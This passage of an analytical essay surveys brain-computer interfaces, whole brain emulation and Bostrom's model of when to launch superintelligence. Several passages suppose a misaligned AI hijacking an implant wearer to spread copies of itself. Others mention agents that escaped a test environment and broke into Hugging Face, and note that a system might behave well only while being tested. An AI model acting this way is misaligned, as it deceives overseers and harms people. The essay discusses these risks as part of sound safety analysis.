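
One can estimate how much information a speech implant carries from

bits per second = (words per minute ÷ 60) × characters per word × bits per character.

English words average roughly six characters, counting the space. Each character carries little information because readers can guess most of them from context. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives a usual range of 1.0 to 1.5 bits per letter and estimates 1.3. At 1.3 bits, Neuralink's 75 words a minute (1.25 a second) comes to 1.25 × 6 × 1.3, or about 9.8 bits per second. The full range gives 7.5 to 11.3.

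Errors reduce this slightly, because a wrong word carries no useful information and the listener doesn't know which words are wrong. The table's figures include a rough deduction for both effects. They are based on the assumptions that healthy people speak at 160 words a minute and that listeners catch every word.

| | Words per minute | Wrong words | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis, 2024 | 32 | 2.5% | 3.9 |
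| Stanford, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% | 5.3 |
| Neuralink, 2026 | 75 | 5.8% | 8.8 |
| Healthy speech | 160 | 0% | 20.8 |

So the fastest of these implants carries less than half as much information as an ordinary voice. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that people may have little more to send. They estimate that people process only about 10 bits per second, while their senses take in about a billion. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* explains that the lower figure is an average across tasks such as typing, speaking, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube. It counts only the choices that affect the result, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard she presses it. Scientific American quotes Meister's conclusion that a person with an implant could communicate with a computer no faster than by telephone.

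The estimate of 10 bits per second is an average rather than a ceiling, since healthy speech runs at about twice that rate. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle, writing for an implant company, concludes from the same evidence that the limit is below 50 bits per second. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), other neuroscientists object that the 10-bit figure applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. This could matter for someone steering a robotic arm, but it doesn't help Musk much, because keeping up with AI mainly takes deliberate thought. Even at 50 bits per second, a perfect implant would be only two or three times as fast as speech.

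Harrell's figures also suggest that the device often isn't what slows a conversation. He produced 180,000 sentences in 3,800 hours, or about 47 an hour. If they averaged ten words each, he produced about eight words a minute, a quarter of the speed the device had reached by 2024. He presumably spent much of the time listening, thinking or doing something else.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains why adding electrodes should bring diminishing returns. More electrodes record more neurons, but only some of that activity can be decoded, and only some of what can be decoded is what the person means to say. The brain of someone about to speak may hold several candidate words, including some she has decided against. A device that sent all of them would be faster, but it would send words she didn't mean to say. If she had to confirm each word, the device could go only as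 fast as she could decide. Jiang concedes that all the estimates come from people using their natural bodies, so there may be a faster inner stream of thought that nobody has measured.

The best defense of Musk's idea is that an implant might carry something other than words. Vikash Gilja of the University of California, San Diego, quoted by Genetic Literacy Project, suggests that Musk is thinking of mental images. Someone who remembers a face can spend minutes describing it and still fail to convey it, whereas sending the image might take a moment. That could be a real gain for an architect or a witness. But the person would need to have the image in full detail, and many people find that a remembered face goes vague as soon as they try to draw it.

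There is even less to gain from sending information into the brain faster. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, one healthy eye already sends the brain roughly ten million bits per second, about as much as an Ethernet connection. The optic nerve isn't what stops people from reading a long proof in a second.

### Whether the human part would still count

Even if engineers built a much faster link, de Garis would expect the electronic part to dwarf the biological one. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who supports merging, largely agrees and expects direct connection to keep people level with machines for only a couple of extra decades. If the two parts started out equal and only the electronic one doubled each year, the brain would supply less than a thousandth of the total after ten years.

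However, a brain that did only a small share of the computation could still have a larger share of the control. Urban's example of hunger supports this. The limbic system is much worse at planning than the cortex, yet people put a lot of planning into getting dinner. In the same way, a brain could supply the wants and a far larger machine could work out how to satisfy them. niplav answers that the machine, unlike the cortex, would be a more intelligent system with goals of its own. Evolution also shaped both parts of the brain in bodies where neither could survive without the other. An AI could survive without its human and would have a reason to get rid of her if its goals were different, so the analogy with hunger holds only if the AI is already aligned.

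Sotala and Yampolskiy may have a better reply, which is that the result depends on what people attach to their brains. An extension that worked on the same principles as the brain and grew into it gradually might leave a person's values mostly unchanged. (Whether the person would survive if it eventually replaced their whole brain is a separate question.) But a brain-like extension would lack whatever advantages other designs have, so a pure machine would probably still outperform it. People could choose such an extension without being outcompeted only if something limited the pure machines.

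Competition would otherwise work against the human part, as it does in teams without implants. An article in The Conversation made this point against Musk in 2017, when people could still do some things that machines did poorly. As machines improve, there is less reason to include a person. niplav adds that the AI would have to spend time translating increasingly strange ideas into concepts its human partner could understand, and a rival AI without a partner could skip this step.

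Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, expresses a similar worry as a simple model of consent. The model assumes that a decision is authentically a person's own only if the thinking that settles it happens in her brain. The brain and machine can't exchange more information than the brain can process, so her capacity to consent has a fixed upper limit however powerful the machine becomes. If AI grows exponentially, it eventually passes that limit. As a solution, Kitamura proposes adding laboratory-grown brain tissue, which risks changing who the person is.

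The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, but the assumption is reasonable. If a machine settles a question outside a person's head, it is hard to say that the person decided it. How much this matters depends on how many decisions people need to make. Deciding whether to accept a painful medical treatment, for example, takes very few bits. A fixed capacity could be enough for people to direct the machines if they kept it for the choices that matter most.

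### Enhancement, merging and reading preferences

The philosopher Robert Long separates three ways in which brain-computer interfaces might make advanced AI safer, and niplav's essay goes through arguments about each.

**Enhancement** would make people better at working on alignment. niplav's list of possibilities includes looking up facts during a conversation, holding about eleven items in mind instead of seven, and sending a colleague a complicated mental model without explaining it. More working memory would be particularly valuable because it would change what the brain can do, not only how fast it exchanges information with a computer. But no trial described here attempts to increase working memory. Researchers who want to make AI more capable could buy the same implants, so enhancement might speed up alignment and capabilities research equally.

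**Merging** is the least clearly defined, and niplav could not find a public explanation of how it would make AI go well. In one version, a person with an implant would have the definite job of doing an AI's long-term planning, where bad aims might do most harm, while the machine handled the short-term steps. This would make the system much slower, and the machine might still choose steps that served a different goal. In most other versions, a person with an implant would give an AI much the same instructions and corrections that she could have typed, but faster.

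Faster interaction helps only for a while. niplav observes that if an implant makes a supervisor twice as effective, an AI that becomes twice as capable cancels the advantage. Genewein and colleagues estimated that effective computing power grows tenfold a year. If supervision had to keep pace with that growth, a twofold advantage would last less than four months.

**Reading preferences** means using the implant to collect better information about what people want. An AI could show someone possible outcomes and learn from her brain's response to each, perhaps in more detail than she could give in a spoken answer. She doesn't have to keep up with the AI, so the limit of 10 bits per second is less of a problem. Several months of recording could contain a lot of evidence.

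It is less clear what the evidence would show. A smoker who is trying to quit may respond strongly to a cigarette, so an AI that relied on this response would keep offering him one, even though he would say no if asked. niplav doubts that the brain keeps what people ultimately want separate from their habits and the means they use to get it. Brain recordings could still supplement what people say, for example by revealing that someone approved a plan without paying attention. But only the person can decide which of their reactions they endorse, and that again takes deliberate thought. Developers would also still have to make the AI act on what it learns.

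If a device could alter brain activity as well as read it, an AI could use the device to measure people's satisfaction and to change it directly. This would bring back the problem of the machine that alters people's brains so that they want whatever is easiest to supply.

### Outside control and lasting tyranny

niplav thinks a misaligned AI with write access to someone's nervous system could hijack her and use her to spread copies of itself. People have had a lot of practice at resisting manipulation through speech, because other people have always tried it. The brain has never had to withstand hostile signals sent straight to its neurons. Someone whose feelings changed in this way might not notice any intrusion, especially if she had learned to treat the AI's suggestions as her own thoughts.

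A device that only reads avoids most of this danger, but it makes surveillance easier. Dictatorships are vulnerable partly because people who seem loyal may be waiting for a chance to turn on them. A dictatorship that could detect disloyalty before anyone acted on it would remove one of the main reasons such governments fall. If it could also stimulate fear or affection, it might prevent opposition from forming. niplav cites an earlier essay that, for these reasons, treats these interfaces as a risk factor for stable, worldwide totalitarianism.

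Present devices are a long way from this. They require brain surgery, they record from small areas that mostly control movement, and their decoders learn from many hours of willing effort. A prisoner who refused to attempt the training sentences would give a speech decoder very little data to learn from. But developers are trying to remove these obstacles. Merge Labs wants a device that as many people as possible can use, eventually perhaps one worn outside the head, and Jiang notes that researchers can already reconstruct some of the meaning of language people only imagine. A government wouldn't need accurate readings, since people who believed it could read their minds might censor their own thoughts.

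Manufacturers could partly protect wearers by selling devices that cannot stimulate the brain, processing recordings on the device so that no company holds them, and sending nothing until the wearer confirms it. Waiting for confirmation would slow communication, so a company competing on speed might drop that safeguard. In many countries, employers are a more immediate worry than dictators. If implants gave office workers even a small advantage, those who refused one could find it harder to get a job, which would make consent less voluntary.

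### Access or understanding

Suppose a mathematician has a perfect link and wants to understand the original proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If each of the proof's 17 million lines carries 40 bits, a link that transmits a billion bits per second would deliver all of it in under a second. Thinking it through at 10 bits per second would take her more than two years without sleep. A shorter proof with a good explanation would help her much more than the link, and she could read it on paper.

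Musk would presumably reply that the knowledge could go straight into someone's brain. Jiang argues that this can't work for physical skills. A pianist's ability depends on the size of her hands, the strength of her fingers and years of correcting mistakes by ear, so a pattern of activity copied from her brain would not fit anyone else's body. Jiang leaves open whether implants could write factual knowledge. Writing a single fact might be possible one day. But to understand a proof, a mathematician has to connect it to other things she knows, which differ from one mathematician to the next. An engineer would have to work out different changes for each brain, in effect doing the mathematician's learning for her.

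Jiang thinks stimulation might instead help people learn faster by making the brain more ready to change while they practise. This would not need much bandwidth, and it looks like the most promising use of an implant for comprehension because the mathematician would do the thinking herself and keep what she learned.

The brain-computer link Urban describes could do harm if it worked as intended. If an AI's answer arrives with the feeling of "I got it", a person loses the usual signal that she doesn't understand something, so she has less reason to ask for an explanation. Her colleagues could test whether she understands the answer by switching off the link and giving her a related problem.

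## Copying brains into computers

Whole brain emulation would copy a person's whole brain in software. An exact enough copy of a mathematician's brain would contain her understanding, which a brain implant can't transfer to another mathematician. Researchers still use the definitions in *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford.

The roadmap distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outward results as the original, while an emulation has to produce them by the same internal process. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the writer had never recorded, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the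 writer would either have the memory or say that it didn't.

### From tissue to a working program

The first step is to preserve a brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and image each slice. Most of the workshop's participants thought the images would have to show details 5 nanometres across, in slices 50 nanometres thick, because the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres wide. No known method can scan a living brain in that much detail, so the scan destroys the brain.

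Software then lines up the images, follows each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, where neurons connect. This produces a wiring diagram called a connectome, which people have to check for mistakes. Next, neuroscientists need equations for how each type of cell responds to its inputs and how its connections change with experience. Finally, they run the model in a simulated body and compare it with the original. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training an animal before the scan and checking whether the emulation remembers what the animal learned.

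The plan assumes that engineers can leave out most of the physical detail. Someone who emulates an old games console has to reproduce its logic but not the current in every transistor, because small electrical variations don't change the logic. In a turbulent fluid, tiny movements affect large ones, so they can't be left out. If the brain is more like the fluid, emulation may be impossible. Most of the workshop's participants guessed that an emulation would have to model at least the firing of individual neurons, and perhaps the concentrations of chemicals inside them.

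The bottleneck now is modelling how cells behave. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram for nearly forty years, but nobody has emulated it faithfully. The most advanced simulation reproduces its basic movements but can't learn. An electron microscope shows where a synapse is but reveals little about its chemistry, which helps determine the synapse's strength. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring a brain's function from its structure an unsolved problem. Recordings of neural activity would help, but no one has yet recorded nearly all the neurons of any animal. The closest attempts cover about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and half the neurons in the worm.

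Learning is even harder to model. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, explains that the methods that show individual synapses in detail also destroy the tissue, so researchers can't watch a synapse change over a day. Most existing models leave the strength of every connection fixed. A human emulation built this way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but would never form a new memory.

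### A virtual fly

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium completed a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a model in which each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. Although the model ignores most of the biology, it could predict which neurons respond to a stimulus and identify pathways behind feeding and grooming. Wiring alone evidently carries a lot of information about what a brain does.

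In March 2026 Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, connected this model to a simulated body, and its chief executive announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the work more cautiously. When the virtual fly touches sugar or dust, the program activates the corresponding sensory neurons and runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds. It then reads the activity of a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts it into instructions for actions such as walking, turning or grooming. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs.

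The controllers can already make the fly walk, so the video provides little evidence about the brain model. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* suggests that a simple script would have produced much the same video by making the fly groom when dusty, eat when it found sugar and otherwise walk forward. Researchers at the University of Washington then attached a simulation of the worm's roughly 300 neurons to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that this fly walked too, even though worms have no legs. Shiu agrees that Eon's fly isn't a full copy, and the company acknowledges that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

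Newer maps fill some of the gaps. Eon's model had no nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, where about 15,000 neurons turn commands into leg movements. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* (2026) describes a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which an international team announced in September 2026. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that another map, published in June, traces how the nervous system interacts with the rest of the body. Researchers could use these maps to test whether a modelled brain can move the legs without a controller that can already do so.

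### From a fly to a person

The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. It contains slightly fewer neurons than a fly's brain but about ten times as many synapses. The table combines figures from Zanichelli and colleagues with the 2026 memo's count of human synapses. The mouse total assumes that synapses are as dense throughout the brain as they are in the cortex.

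| | Neurons | Synapses | Volume (mm³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly brain | 140,000 | 50 million | 0.04 |
| Mapped piece of mouse cortex | 120,000 | 523 million | 1 |
| Whole mouse brain | 70 million | about 220 billion | about 440 |
| Human brain | 86 billion | 170 trillion | about 1.2 million |

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, but 3.4 million times as many synapses and 30 million times the volume. Microscopes have to image the whole volume, so comparing neuron counts understates the scanning work about fiftyfold. It also leaves out the chemistry of each synapse, the rules by which synapses change, and the differences between individuals. An average fly brain may be good enough for studying flies, but preserving a particular person requires a map of that person's own wiring.

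The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require a cost of about one cent per neuron. AI could do most of the checking, which is now the most expensive part. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate for the mouse of $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. But the tissue would still have to be cut, stained and imaged. The 2026 memo estimates that imaging a human brain would occupy about 16,000 microscopes for a year and cost very roughly $4 billion. This assumes a combination of fast optics and sample preparation that nobody has yet achieved.

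More money would pay for more microscopes, but it wouldn't as easily produce an understanding of how neurons learn. Fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away, and the philosopher Saad (2025) accepts that it may take at least that long. AI could shorten this considerably, but according to the memo, even a superintelligence would probably need about a year, because cultured neurons take months to mature and a careful team would emulate a mouse before risking a person.

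### The case for copying people

Supporters think emulation could be worth waiting for because an emulation would begin with a human's knowledge and values. An emulation of a kind person should already care about people, so in principle its engineers could avoid the alignment problem. Engineers could copy a trusted alignment researcher a thousand times, run the copies faster than a living brain and gradually improve them. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon presents emulation as a way to build safe AI. She does not think the world could stop at emulation, which fits Sotala and Yampolskiy's view that it would mostly provide extra time.

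Running a copied brain would at first be very expensive. According to the 2026 memo, one emulation running at human speed would need about 20,000 leading AI chips, mainly to hold the state of all its synapses in memory. All the world's AI chips at the end of 2026, if used for nothing else, could run about 2,000 emulations. At $2 an hour per chip, one emulation would cost $40,000 an hour.

Speeding up the emulation is also hard. The model has to update every neuron for each tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and all the chips must finish one step before any can begin the next. At five times human speed, each step can last 20 microseconds. The calculation takes about 11 of these, and communication takes much of the rest. At ten times human speed, each step can last only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the calculation alone. So an hour of the emulated person's thought would cost at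 least $8,000, compared with about $200 for a highly paid living expert. If computation per dollar grew 1.5-fold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, emulation would take about nine years to match the expert's price. Better software might shorten this, but it would also make other AI cheaper.

Whether the emulation would keep the original's values depends on the step that researchers understand least. Antidepressants, sleep loss and small genetic differences all change how people learn and feel. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might resemble someone who had taken a strong drug for years, so it could be untrustworthy even if the volunteer was not. Improving the emulation adds another risk. The simplest method would be to make many altered copies and keep those that did best on tests, but selecting for high scores could easily change what the copies cared about.

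A more modest plan would give AI developers one emulation to study as a working example of human values. According to the memo, this would probably add little, because researchers can already interview living people and language models have learned a great deal about values from human writing. That assessment is probably right for values people can express. An emulation might show more about how someone's values change over years of reflection, but that behaviour would also be the hardest to reproduce and check.

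### Whether brain-inspired AI would come first

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that emulation research would be dangerous until it completely succeeded. Researchers must get every important part of the brain right to emulate a person, but an AI developer may need only one useful part. Long before anyone could copy a person, neuroscientists would have partial emulations, such as an accurate model of how a single neuron learns, and AI companies would use them to build more capable machines that don't have any person's values.

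Suppose that emulating a person requires solving twenty problems, that five of the solutions would each improve AI, and that researchers solve the problems in random order. On average, AI developers would get their first useful result after three or four solutions, with about sixteen problems still unsolved.

The essay also warns against using machine learning to fill gaps in knowledge of the brain's biology. If researchers don't know how some part of the brain works, they can train a network to do its job, but the network may do it well in a different way from a human brain. An emulation containing such a network might seem perfectly human for thirty seconds, then become less like the original person as the network kept learning.

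Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene concluded instead that emulation research may not help AI much. One reason, given in the 2008 roadmap, is that engineers could in principle copy all of a brain's parts and run them without knowing why the arrangement produces intelligence, much as someone can copy a program without being able to read it. This is a good defence of mapping connectomes, and the essay expresses some sympathy for that work. It is a weaker defence of modelling, because researchers still don't know the rules by which neurons learn, and an AI developer might want those most.

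A better reply is that machines proved the theorems of 2026 without anyone having emulated a worm, so a lack of neuroscience doesn't seem to be holding AI developers back. The 2026 memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day. But if AI needs so little help from brain research, AGI will almost certainly arrive before the first emulated person, too early for her to work on making it safe. Only a long halt to AI development would change that, and during a halt a new learning algorithm taken from the brain could give a secret AI project the advance it needed. The essay's warning would then matter more than it does today.

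### Copies that compete

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes an economy run by brain emulations, which he calls ems. They mostly live and work in virtual reality, work most of the time and earn barely enough to cover their costs. Most are temporary copies, deleted after a short task. Ordinary humans live comfortably at the margins. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* adds that Hanson expects vast clans copied from about 1,000 people, in an economy that doubles at least every month. After two years of monthly doubling, it would be about 17 million times as large.

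Hanson explains the low wages to Gizmodo in *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*. If owners can quickly make more ems, the wage for a job falls towards the cost of the hardware, plus a share of the cost of training, plus whatever it takes to get two ems to compete for the work. If training an emulated accountant costs a million dollars and her owner makes a million copies, each copy has to earn back only one dollar of that cost. Competition among the copies then pushes the wage down to little more than the rent on the chips each one runs on.

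In a critique for Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan expects employers to copy humble workaholics who have little personal life and serve without complaint, rather than a normal range of people. This seems likely if employers decide whom to copy. The ems would then inherit human knowledge, but their values would come from a few unusually obedient people, selected for traits that most parents wouldn't want in their own children.

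Nobody would use an emulated accountant at $8,000 an hour. Hanson's economy requires emulation to become very cheap before other AI can do the same jobs, which looks much less likely now than when he wrote. His reasoning about wages still applies to any worker that an owner can copy, such as the hospital machine that can both perform surgery and type.

Eckersley and Sandberg conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) that the danger depends largely on the order in which the technologies arrive. They think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slow computers would make its effects more gradual. More tentatively, they suggest scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, which would increase the number of emulations at the start. Computers have become far more powerful since 2014, so some of the benefit of early emulation has been lost. But an emulated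 person who needs 20,000 chips would still spread slowly.

Their other main concern is computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe, and would develop it openly, if people can protect their property rights in computing time. If thieves can easily take over computers, emulation could destabilise relations between countries, and openness might make things worse. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July are evidence against the optimistic case. Stealing an emulation would amount to kidnapping a person, or at least a copy of one, and the thief could run as many copies as he had chips for. An emulation's size offers slight protection, since copying three petabytes over a ten-gigabit connection would take about four weeks, long enough for someone to notice.

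### Whether the person survives

Sandberg and Bostrom list increasingly demanding levels of success for brain emulation. One level requires an emulation to keep most of a particular person's memories and skills and to resemble her brain more than anyone else's. A higher level requires it to be conscious as she was, and another requires it to be a continuation of her, so that she could reasonably look forward to its future as her own. Researchers could test for the memories and skills, but it is hard to think of an experiment that would show whether the emulation was conscious as she was or a continuation of her.

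The copy objection starts with an imagined scan that leaves a woman unharmed. She gets up from the table, while a computer runs an emulation of her who remembers lying down on it. She wouldn't agree to be killed just because the emulation was doing well. A real scan would destroy her brain, and it is difficult to see how that could make the emulation her. Apparently, she would die and leave behind someone very like her.

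Derek Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that strict identity matters less than people think. On his view, survival is worth wanting because someone in the future will be connected to you by memory, character and intention, and two people at once can be connected to you in this way. A person who agrees can regard being emulated as about as good as ordinary survival without claiming that the emulation is strictly her. Many people can't believe this when they imagine undergoing the procedure themselves.

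Gradual replacement seems to avoid the problem of making a copy. Surgeons would replace a patient's neurons one at a time with devices that did the same job, while she stayed awake and talked to the surgeons. There would never be two of her, and no single replacement seems large enough to kill her. But if someone kept all the old neurons and reassembled them in their original order, that brain would also have a strong claim to be hers, so gradual replacement may still make a copy, only less obviously. At one neuron a second, the procedure would take more than 2,700 years, and each device would still have to learn exactly as the neuron it replaced did.

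The philosopher Susan Schneider raises a different worry in *Artificial You* (2019). Nobody knows whether a computer chip that does everything a neuron does can support consciousness. If it can't, replacing a person's neurons with chips might gradually end her experience while her body went on talking normally. Schneider suggests putting a chip into a small part of the brain involved in consciousness and asking the patient whether anything has disappeared. If something has, that type of chip is unsuitable. But a chip that sent exactly the right signals to the rest of the brain would make the patient say "no" even if something had disappeared, so that answer would prove little.

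The philosopher David Chalmers has used the same thought experiment to argue that consciousness would survive. If experience faded while every signal stayed the same, the patient would sincerely describe bright colours while seeing only dim ones. She would be badly wrong about her own mind despite reasoning normally, which Chalmers finds very implausible. His argument makes conscious emulations more believable, but experience could still fade, and a volunteer would be risking her life. Schneider's caution seems right for anyone with a healthy brain.

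Much of this matters less if the aim is to preserve knowledge. An emulation of a dead surgeon could remember her cases, teach her methods and correct students as she did, even if it was not her and felt nothing. It would inherit everything she knew, but it is less certain that it would inherit her values, because it might act to relieve pain without anything mattering to it. If technicians could preserve brains quickly enough, hospitals could also wait to scan surgeons until they had died naturally, so nobody would have to risk her life on a theory of identity. If the emulation were conscious, however, it would be someone, whether or not it was her, and her consent to the scan might not cover how it wanted to spend its time.

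## How long to wait, and in what order

Any plan that relies on enhanced or emulated researchers has to delay AI for a long time. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might save many who would otherwise die during the delay. Bostrom (2026) models how long a delay is justified despite these deaths in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation will die fairly soon. If she accepts, she may die on the table or gain many healthy years. If she postpones it, she may get a more skilful surgeon, but she could die while waiting. In his model, he counts only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts possible future people, for later work.

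### A choice between now and never

In the simplest version, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, which works out at an average of 1,400 more years. If superintelligence fails, everyone dies at once. Launching it now raises expected lifespan if

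(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the probability of catastrophe. This is true for any x below about 97%.

This doesn't mean a 97% risk is acceptable. At that level everyone almost certainly dies immediately, and the average is still about 40 years only because of the 3% chance of an extremely long life. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom told a critic that the comparison shows only when life expectancy rises and ignores much of what matters. For example, few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die on the spot.

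The comparison also leaves out the option of waiting. At a 95% risk, launching at once gives an average of 70 more years of life, compared with 40 without superintelligence. But if researchers could cut the risk by about a tenth each year, waiting 16 years to launch would give about 770. The threshold depends heavily on how many years of life superintelligence would add. If it added only 20, launching at once would raise life expectancy only at risks below a third.

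### Waiting for safer AI

To find the best time to launch, let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. Suppose that safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe at a steady rate k. Waiting longer makes the launch safer, but some people die who would have lived to benefit from it. The formula in Bostrom's appendix implies that the two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

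(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k).

People should wait while the risk is above this threshold and launch when it falls to that level. With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and k = 0.1, the threshold is 0.0243 / 0.125, or about 19%.

At that point another year of research would lower the risk by about 1.9 percentage points. In the same year 2.5% of people would die, and a launch would have had an 81% chance of saving them, so the delay would lower the average person's chance of survival by about 2 points. The year of ordinary life that people have while they wait makes up for the small difference.

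If the risk starts at 50%, the waiting time is

ln(0.50 / 0.194) / 0.1,

or about 9.5 years. Expected lifespan rises from 700 years with an immediate launch to about 900. Bostrom's own table gives 9.4 years, because he measures progress as a fall of exactly 10% each year, which makes k about 0.105.

The figure of 1,400 years, which one reader called arbitrary, makes little difference in this version. If a successful launch made people immortal, the threshold would rise only from 19.4% to 20%. The speed of safety research matters much more. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is 3.9 years if research halves the risk each year, because the work is soon done. If research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, people should launch at once, because waiting achieves too little. The best wait is longest when research is slow but still fast enough to justify waiting.

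The assumption of a constant death rate also matters. If people have 40 years left on average, the model has one person in forty, or 2.5%, dying each year. About 170,000 people actually die each day, which is about 62 million a year out of roughly 8.2 billion, or 0.76%. The actual rate is lower because most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. A one-year delay therefore means about 205 million deaths in the model and about 62 million in reality.

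With a death rate of 0.76%, the threshold falls to about 6% and the wait grows from 9.5 years to about 21. That rate is somewhat too low, because today's population would age during the wait and die faster. Under Bostrom's other assumptions, the best wait is therefore between 9.5 and about 21 years. His simplification overstates the harm of short delays and so understates how long the best delay is.

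### Discounting and risk aversion

Many people care less about benefits in the distant future. Bostrom models this with a discount rate, typically 3%, which makes each year of life count for about 3% less than the year before. A life expectancy of 1,400 years then counts as about 33 years, and one of 40 years as about 18. Discounting alone lowers the highest risk worth taking from 97% to 44% when the choice is between now and never.

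If life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, that threshold rises to 72%. Risk aversion lowers it, because risk-averse people value the first extra decades of life more than later ones. Bostrom uses a curve from health economics on which 35 times as much life is worth about 14 times as much.

The table gives the best waiting times in each version. Each row adds one change to the row above. Research cuts the risk by 10% a year in the first three columns and by 1% a year in the last.

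| Version of the model | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 50% risk, slow research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | no wait |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 29.1 years |
| With life twice as good after launch | no wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | no wait |
| With risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 4.4 years |

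Bostrom concludes that the best delays tend to be modest unless the starting risk is very high and research is fairly slow. The first three columns mostly support this. In the last column, the best delay ranges from zero to 29 years, depending on how much people value the distant future and how good they expect it to be. Nobody knows how fast safety research reduces the risk, so it is hard to say which column applies.

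A modest delay can also end in a very dangerous launch. In the version with risk aversion, when research cuts the risk that everyone dies by 10% a year and that risk starts at 50% or more, people launch once it has fallen to about 21%.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may not advance at a steady rate. Until AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once a developer has built AGI but not yet released it widely, researchers can test the real system and use it in their research. Bostrom supposes that the risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the following five years, and 2% after that.

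Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year during the five years it takes to build AGI, reaching about 30%. The first 3.6 months of a pause then bring it down to 21%, reducing it as much as 3.4 years of research before AGI did. The next year brings it down to 15%. The best pause in this case lasts 1.3 years, ending just as progress slows. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before releasing it on a large scale.

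He also works out the best plan if people could choose how fast to build AGI. In the same example, it is to build AGI immediately and then pause for about four years. Compared with taking five years to build it, this brings the launch forward by more than two years but raises the risk at launch from about 15% to about 20%. The faster plan is still better overall because delay counts heavily against a plan in the model.

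The advice relies on two further assumptions. The first is that an AGI does no serious harm while researchers study it. This assumption may be the weakest part of the plan, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July escaped from a test environment. The second is that whoever builds AGI can stop without being overtaken. Bostrom would like the leading company to use its lead to pause, but he estimates that lead at a few months. It might cover the first 3.6 months but not the year that follows, so a longer pause would need an agreement between companies or action by governments.

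In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the new system is. Its risk is equally likely to be any of seven levels, from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. Researchers test the system repeatedly, and its chance of failing each test equals its risk. A test at the outset would lower their estimate of the risk to about 20% if the system passed and raise it to about 80% if it failed. The best plan is then to launch sooner after passes and later after failures, instead of on a fixed date.

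This is a sensible improvement, and it resembles Amodei's checkpoints. But the results of Bostrom's tests depend only on how dangerous the system is. A system that recognised a test and behaved well until it ended would pass too often, and the most dangerous systems might be the best at this.

### Who the model leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to Bostrom counting only people alive today. Much of Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the far future, and a catastrophe would prevent them all from existing. Häggström thinks Bostrom can't avoid responsibility by describing the result as a calculation from one point of view, since Bostrom chose which calculation to publish first.

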